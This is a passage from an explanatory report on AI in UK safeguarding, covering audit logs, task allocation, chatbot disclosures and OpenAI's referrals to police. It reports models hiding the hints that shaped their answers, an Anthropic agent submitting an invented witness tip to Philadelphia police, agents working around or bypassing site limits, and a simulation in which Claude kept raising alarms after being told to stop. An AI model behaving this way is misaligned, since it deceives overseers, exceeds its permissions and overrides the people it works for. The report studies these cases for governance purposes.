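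In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the approach with 12 openly available models and 498 questions, and the rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. By a count of keywords, the models mentioned hints about 88% of the time in their working but only 29% of the time in their answers to users. Many products show users only the answer, so a council that relied on the answer alone would miss most of these mentions.

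When the hint was a user's opinion, the models acknowledged it only 54% of the time. This is a good reason to log the prompts staff write. If Shah had written "I'm minded to close this, please summarise the file", the summary might have favoured closure without mentioning her remark.

Asking AI models to disclose what influenced their answers is of limited help. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 models with misleading hints, which they mentioned in 20.7% of trials. That figure overstates the problem because it includes trials when there was little reason to mention the hint because the model had ignored it. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them made no significant difference. When Mehta instructed them to report any hints, they always did, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none.

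*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic experiment, which changed single details in job, loan and university applications to find ones that affected the decision without appearing in the stated reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified the applicant as belonging to a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other, though each explanation would have looked sensible on its own.

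There is also good evidence that explanations are informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether reading a model's explanation helped other models predict what it would do in a similar case, such as a patient who differed only in age. They measured the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

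A rise in accuracy from 70% to 79% would count as a 30% gain (0.09/0.30). Across 18 models, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations were also more useful than those written by other models, including stronger ones. But 5–15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car continue towards four men, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, its answer was to swerve into the men.

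These results are compatible, because an explanation can usually help and still leave out something important. Newer models may do better, but a council would have to test its own tool to find out. Meanwhile, the explanation is worth keeping as evidence about the software and as a list of claims for a caseworker to check.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation would only account for the model's output. Shah's reasons include what Amy's mother told her on the phone, why she disagreed with Cole and how much risk she was prepared to accept until the next day. If a model wrote the decision section, it could turn the six short sentences of the first record into something like the second, with plausible reasons that she never had. The log would help to expose this if the raw output and the final reasons were almost identical, though she might have agreed with every word. As a simple precaution,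 the supervisor could write her decision and main reason before the tool drafts anything, then correct the draft to match.

### Public registers and required logs

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for telling the public how a public body uses a tool. It covers tools that interact directly with the public or significantly influence decisions affecting the public. Each record has a short summary, followed by details of who owns the tool, how it fits into decisions, what data it uses, what the risks are and how people oversee it. The government requires central departments and certain other national bodies to publish these records, and encourages the rest of the public sector, including councils, to do so.

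The Disclosure and Barring Service's record of its AI summary tool was useful because it let an outsider, Illingworth, find a gap in the tool's safeguards that a parent or journalist could not have found from an individual case. But the record describes the tool in general, so a person whose referral the service closed cannot learn from it what the summary of their own case left out. The service would need a log of that case to show them.

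Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Articles 19 and 26 require suppliers and the organisations using the systems to keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

These duties have the same gaps as the Act's high-risk list. The Act also does not specify that the log must show who checked an output for most high-risk systems, but for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the log must name the people who verified the result. Article 12 does not require anyone to record why they agreed with the software.

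Six months is also a short time to keep logs in safeguarding. If a council wrongly closes a child's case when she is seven, she may not ask about it until she is an adult. If the council deleted the log after the six-month minimum, she could read the decision but not find out what the software had shown the person who made it.

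## Which safeguarding tasks can be given to AI

Even with a perfect audit trail, a council still has to decide which tasks to give to software. It should decide task by task rather than approve or ban AI as a whole, because typing up a meeting has little in common with removing a child from home. The table divides the work into eight tasks and compares the mistakes software could make in each. The fifth column covers whether the accountable decision-maker could still give the reasons for a decision as her own.

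| Task | Can people see and undo mistakes? | Which way do mistakes fall? | Force? | Can a person own the reasons? | Give it to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe | Mostly, while the recording and the worker's memory last | Either way | No | Yes, once she has corrected the note | Yes |
| Search | Wrong results yes, missing ones rarely | Towards missed harm | No | Yes, if she reads what it finds | Yes, alongside her own reading |
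| Draft | False statements more easily than omissions | Either way | No | Only if she decided before it wrote | Yes, except the reasons |
| Flag | False alarms yes, silence no | Either way | No | Yes, after reading the context | Yes, if someone has time to read the flags |
| Recommend | Partly, but the advice also sways whoever checks it | Either way | Indirectly | Only if the evidence supports it independently | Sometimes, after she has formed a view |
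| Escalate to a trained colleague | Yes, the colleague can send it back | Towards needless attention | Not yet | Yes, the colleague forms her own | Yes, within a limit on numbers |
| Close | Rarely, because nobody looks again | Towards missed harm | No | No, if nobody read the case | No |
| Compel | Seldom fully | Towards unwarranted intervention | Yes | No, if software made the choice | No |

Transcription is a good task to give to AI partly because the social worker was in the room. The British Association of Social Workers advised practitioners to keep taking notes and watching for non-verbal cues during assessments, according to Community Care. The social worker can then check the AI's draft against those notes.

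Even so, a tool can save time by shortening the conversation with the person being assessed, as well as the paperwork. The Department of Health and Social Care credits Swindon's pilot in adult social care with a 63% cut in administrative time. The average assessment conversation fell from 90 minutes to 30, and the write-up from four hours to one and a half. Together they fell from five and a half hours to two, or by about 64%, so the 63% figure may include the conversation itself. A social worker who no longer stops to write can discuss the same things in less time. But an older woman who needs an hour before she raises a concern about her nephew might not raise it in a half-hour conversation.

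Some search tools answer questions about practice without handling any individual case. Staff at Peterborough's council built one, an assistant called Hey Geraldine, from the knowledge of an experienced occupational therapist. It has answered more than 1,200 questions and saved about 15 minutes each time, or roughly 300 hours. A colleague who knows the job can recognise a bad answer about practice without having met the person who needs care.

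An AI tool meant to flag concerns can end up ruling them out, even if nobody decided that it should. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), a guide for care providers, describes sensors that listen for disturbances at night and alert staff. This reduces the need for intrusive checks, so residents sleep better. But once a care home stops its rounds, nobody looks in on a resident until morning unless a sensor raises an alert. A home should test what its sensors miss before it drops the checks, especially for a resident who might be too frightened to call out.

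Compulsory powers are at the other end of the table. Under section 46 of the Children Act 1989, a police officer can take a child into police protection for up to 72 hours without a court order, if the officer has reasonable cause to believe the child would otherwise be likely to suffer significant harm. In O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary (1997), a case about an arrest, the House of Lords held that an officer may rely on what others tell him but must form the suspicion himself, so an instruction from a superior was not enough. By the same reasoning, an officer could use an alert as information about a child, but could not remove the child just because software recommended it.

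### Why escalation is easier to justify than closure

Suppose software sorts 1,000 referrals, of which 50 concern a child in serious danger. It sends the 100 it ranks as most worrying to a supervisor to read within the hour, and 40 of those do concern a child in serious danger. The mistake with the other 60 is that the supervisor read them sooner than she needed to, and she can return them to the ordinary queue.

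The software also closes the 600 least worrying referrals, and only 1% of those concern a child in serious danger, compared with 5% of all referrals. The supplier could fairly call that accurate, but nobody has read the referrals of the six children in serious danger.

The council also learns more from escalating cases than from closing them. Within a week it knows that 60 of the 100 urgent referrals were false alarms, and it can adjust the software. It learns nothing about the 600 closed cases unless somebody refers one of the children again or a reviewer opens a sample of the files.

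The argument depends on who receives the escalation. A supervisor can reverse an escalation to a trained colleague, but nobody can make an abusive father forget that his daughter has told someone. Sending a concern to a parent or the police therefore needs stronger grounds than sending it to a colleague.

Some narrow kinds of closure are harmless. Software can merge two copies of the same referral, since the remaining copy stays open. However, it would have to reliably tell copies from separate reports, because a second report of the same bruise from a different teacher is new evidence.

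### What floods of escalation cost

Each unnecessary escalation takes only a few minutes to read, but it delays everything behind it. If referrals arrive at random, the simplest model of a queue gives the average time from arrival to decision as

T = 1/(μ − λ),

where λ is the average number arriving each day and μ is the number the team can handle. A team that can handle 100 a day and receives 90 takes a tenth of a working day on average. If software adds nine alerts a day, the average becomes a full day. A 10% increase in work has made the wait ten times as long, and at 100 a day the queue would grow without limit. Real teams deal with urgent cases first and stay late, so the delay would fall mainly on children whose referrals looked less serious.

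Online services already produce more reports than police can easily sort. The CyberTipline, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, received more than 36 million reports in 2023, most of them from technology companies. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found in 2024 that police forces struggled to tell which reports to pursue first, partly because many lacked basic information. Reports made by people can also become too numerous. In 2010, New South Wales raised its threshold for mandatory reports from risk of harm to risk of significant harm, after an inquiry found that its child protection agency was receiving too many reports that did not need its powers.

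Suppliers have little reason to limit the number of alerts. A company whose software misses a suicidal pupil may face a lawsuit and terrible publicity, while school staff have to deal with the false alarms. Suppliers will therefore tend to set the alert threshold low, which is a form of defensive practice. A school could resist this by agreeing in advance how many alerts its staff can read properly in a day, and requiring the supplier to report how many proved useful. If real concerns regularly exceed what staff can handle, the school needs more staff, because raising the threshold would only hide the shortage.

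### What governments and regulators recommend

Official bodies across Britain broadly agree that people should make the final decisions. The *AI Guide for the social care sector in Wales*, from the national workforce body Social Care Wales, tells staff that their experience, judgement and human connection should always take precedence. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates care in England, published a statement on AI in May 2026. According to VODG, which represents charities that support disabled people, the commission wants AI to support human decisions, will not approve individual products and will judge care providers' use of AI under its existing standards.

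The Scottish position appears stricter. CELCIS's *AI Glossary for Childrens Social Care* describes automated decision-making as "not permitted" where it significantly affects children or families. This is a good rule for practice, but it is stricter than UK data protection law, which allows some such decisions with safeguards. The Scottish Government's *Interim Guidance on the use of AI in health and social care* (2026) describes a consensus on broader aims, including safety, privacy, less inequality and respect for human rights. These aims can conflict. For example, an acoustic sensor that keeps an older man safe at night also reduces his privacy by picking up sound in his bedroom.

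In England the main document is *AI in social care*, the November guidance from the Department for Education and the Department of Health and Social Care. It is aimed mostly at councils and comes with a quick guide for practitioners. The departments describe it as a foundation they expect to add to. The tasks ministers chose to publicise were transcribing and summarising notes, translating, searching complex case histories and identifying gaps in support. These all belong in the upper half of the table, though deciding that someone's support has a gap takes more judgement than finding a date in a file.

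The September guide for care providers requires a member of care staff to check the accuracy of any care plan that AI helps to write. The department also concedes that there is little evidence that generative AI can produce truly personalised plans. A plan could be accurate in every line and still fit almost any woman of 84, so a check for accuracy alone would miss the lack of personalisation.

The shared principle that a human makes the final decision leaves several questions open. If software ranks 300 referrals and the supervisor reaches only the top 80 by Friday, she has made every final decision herself, but the software has in effect decided which 220 families wait. It is also unclear whether anyone has made a decision when a sensor raises no alert. The principle does not settle how much time a reviewer needs, either. CQC's *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* does acknowledge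 that human oversight can increase workload and that accountability can be unclear when things go wrong. *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds* (Lepone, 2026) reports that care managers have noticed the uncertainty and that a charity has called for more help with using AI safely.

### When a child tells a chatbot

A pupil types into a homework chatbot at 11pm on a Friday that her stepfather comes into her room. No teacher is present, so the software receives the disclosure first.

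The Department for Education's product safety standards for schools and colleges, *Generative AI*, updated in January 2026, cover this situation in more detail than any of the guidance on social care. A product for learners should recognise a disclosure that suggests a safeguarding issue and alert staff. The supplier should collect the contact details of the designated safeguarding lead (DSL) during set-up, confirm them before switching the product on, and send the DSL high-risk alerts within an agreed time. The product should also notify the DSL of repeated disclosures and of signs that a pupil is becoming emotionally dependent on it.

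The department lists signs of distress for a product to detect, including mentions of self-harm, phrases such as "no one will help", refusal to end a session and a spike in use at night. The response should range from pointing the pupil to support pages to alerting the DSL, depending on how serious the signs are. The product should always direct the pupil to human help and never encourage secrecy. Teachers, similarly, should not promise a child that they will tell nobody.

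Under these standards, software escalates concerns and the DSL decides what to do, which is the right division. The weak point is the "agreed timescale", which the department does not specify. It expects products to watch for unusual use at night, but a DSL only has to be available during school hours in term time. If the alert goes to a mailbox that nobody opens until Monday, the girl spends the weekend in the house with her stepfather, perhaps believing that she has told someone who will help. Before launch, the school and supplier should agree who will receive urgent alerts out of hours, which could be the council's emergency duty team. Until a person has replied, the chatbot should tell her plainly that nobody has read her message yet, and how to reach Childline or the police.

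The DSL also needs the girl's exact words, because a label such as "family concern, high" would not be enough to judge what had happened. The standards ask for routine reports to teachers on pupils' emotional engagement that do not directly disclose what pupils typed, which is sensible for a class list but not for a disclosure. The chatbot should acknowledge what she wrote, keep the whole conversation for the DSL and avoid investigating. If it asked "Did he touch you?" and she answered yes, a defence lawyer might later argue that the software had suggested the allegation.

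### OpenAI's alerts to parents and police

Many children will confide in a general chatbot that no school has set up. OpenAI described its procedure for ChatGPT in August and September 2025. When its software detects that a user may be planning to hurt others, a small trained team reviews the conversation and may refer it to the police if it finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, reviewers also look at signs of acute distress, and the company contacts the parent if the reviewers judge it necessary. At the time, OpenAI did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, citing privacy.

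Having a person review a case does not guarantee the right decision. In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account over violent content. Its staff considered telling the Canadian police but concluded that there was no credible and imminent threat. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police and told the Canadian government that the new criteria would have led it to refer this one. Whether the original decision was defensible depends on what the reviewers could see at the time and how many similar accounts they were looking at.

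In July, OpenAI announced that it would notify parents with linked accounts when a teenager broke its rules on violence, according to *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026). By November, it also planned to withhold practical details about weapons from teenagers even when they showed no violent intent, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026).

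More than 200 referrals in a quarter is more than two a day, very few for a service with so many users. Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no baseline. The figure could reflect careful reviewers or software that misses most threats. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how many conversations the software flagged, how many the reviewers read and how many referrals the police found useful. OpenAI is due to start publishing regular reports in early 2027.

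Common Sense Media, an American charity that assesses children's media, called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after it failed in five areas of independent testing (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reports that the alerts also failed. A parent who has linked accounts with their child may assume that no alert means the child is safe, just as a care home may assume a resident is safe because a sensor has not gone off.

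Alerting parents makes sense when a boy is thinking about suicide and his mother would take him to hospital, but it could be dangerous when a parent is the cause of his distress. A DSL can look up the family's history and ring the council before deciding whether to tell the parents. A company reviewer usually has only the conversation, and the boy has no way to find out who made the decision or ask them to reconsider.

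### Whether software can have a duty to report abuse

A legal duty to report can fall on an individual or an organisation, but not on software, which is not a legal person. American federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline once they have actual knowledge of it. In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 contains a similar duty for services where users share content with each other, which report to the National Crime Agency. A company can use software to find the material and send the report, but the company faces the penalties if it fails to report. In November 2026 OpenAI released a new detection tool, described in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, along with resources for other developers.

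Fully automatic reports can be less useful than ones that a person has checked. In United States v. Wilson (2021), a federal appeals court held that the police should have obtained a warrant before opening files that Google's software had reported, because no Google employee had looked at them. Other American appeals courts have disagreed. Human review has limits too. In 2022, The New York Times reported on a father who had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google's software flagged the images, and a reviewer who did not know about the appointment agreed. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account.

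Other duties belong to individual professionals. Since 2015, teachers, health professionals and social workers in England and Wales have had to report female genital mutilation to the police when a girl under 18 tells them about it or they see physical signs. The duty is personal, so a teacher cannot fulfil it by telling the designated safeguarding lead or, presumably, by letting software send an alert.

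The wider duty to report child sexual abuse in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 is harder to apply to chatbots. As the government introduced it in Parliament, the duty applied to adults who worked with children and were given reason to suspect an offence, for example because a child told them. "Person" in English legislation can include a company, but a duty on people aged 18 or over is plainly meant for human beings. If the girl tells only the chatbot and nobody opens the alert, it is doubtful that any adult has been given reason to suspect an offence, so the duty might never arise. A school could close this gap by naming the person who must read each disclosure and treating an unread alert as a failure in itself.

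### The false tip in Philadelphia

An AI agent can also contact the authorities when nobody has told it anything. At 11.27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to recall someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the fullest account of the incident.

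The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached a detective. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic lists submitting sensitive forms among four kinds of unintended action and judges that the cases it found had minimal real-world effect. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company attributes most of these cases to "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction instead of stopping, and is changing its training. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

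In the Philadelphia case, the model was completing a task it had made up, and the tip form needed a witness. Nothing had blocked the model, so persistence does not seem to explain the tip very well. Many councils also accept referrals through online forms. If an agent submitted a made-up account of a child screaming at a real address, a social worker might visit the family, as happened in Haringey after an anonymous letter, but she would have no informant to question.

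The police were also lucky that the tip went to spam. They did not explain why it did, but if a filter put it there, an automatic closure saved the city, and it could just as easily discard a genuine tip from a frightened witness.

The incident is a good reason to give agents a short list of permitted actions instead of a list of forbidden ones, because whoever writes the forbidden list will forget something. An agent working on safeguarding cases could search and draft freely but would need a person's approval before sending anything outside the organisation. If someone had read a daily list of submitted forms, Anthropic could have found the tip on 19 July.

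An agent might also report a concern on its own judgement. In May 2025 Anthropic warned, in a passage quoted by BGR, that agents running its Opus model could make mistakes if users gave them incomplete or misleading information and encouraged them to act boldly on ethical matters. In a later simulation, Claude kept raising the alarm about a failed safety test after a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive had told it to stop, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026). Because researchers constructed the scenario, it does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

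Managers sometimes close child protection cases wrongly, and a colleague who refuses to drop the matter can save a child. Some people would therefore want an AI agent to go over a manager's head when it disagrees. But a social worker who does this has usually met the family and will have to justify herself afterwards, while an agent may have read only half the file. The council can keep most of the benefit by letting the agent send its objection to a named senior practitioner who does not manage the case and must reply in writing. The agent should have no means of contacting the police or the family.

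### The case for giving AI more

Anyone who wants to restrict AI has to consider that the current system also leaves children without help. A school that opens for seven hours a day on 190 days a year is closed for about 85% of the year's hours, and its DSL need not be on duty then. In the Crime Survey for England and Wales, about three quarters of adults who had suffered rape or assault by penetration as children said they had told nobody at the time. If even a few such children would tell a chatbot, one that is available at night could reach some whom no teacher does.

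That is a strong argument for software that listens and escalates, but it gives little support to software that closes cases. At midnight the girl needs somebody to act, and an automatic closure would only refuse her faster. Night cover needs funding, however, and a government that funds the chatbot without the duty team will mostly produce alerts that nobody reads.

The argument from accuracy and unmet need is harder to answer, because it applies to closure as well. Six of the 600 referrals that the software rated least worrying concerned a child in danger. A tired supervisor reading all 600 might miss three of the six. In that case, automatic closure would leave three more children in danger than the supervisor would, but it would save 100 hours of reading, at ten minutes a referral. If social workers spent those hours on families already known to be at high risk, they might protect more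 than three children. A council that rejects automatic closure is also choosing to leave some children without help, though it will probably never know which ones.

Nobody can dismiss that calculation on principle alone, since the extra children protected matter as much as the three. But every number in it is invented, and a council would have to measure the real ones, including what social workers did with the time. The hours might go on a heavier caseload or be cut in the next budget. A council could also free the same 100 hours without leaving any referral unread. Swindon reported saving two and a half hours on each write-up, which would add up to 100 hours over 40 assessments.

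A council that still wanted to test automatic closure could first have the software mark the referrals it would close while supervisors kept reading all of them. After a year, the council would know how many children in danger the software would have turned away and how many the supervisors had. The council would save no time during the test, and even a good result would not give it the legal power to stop reading referrals.
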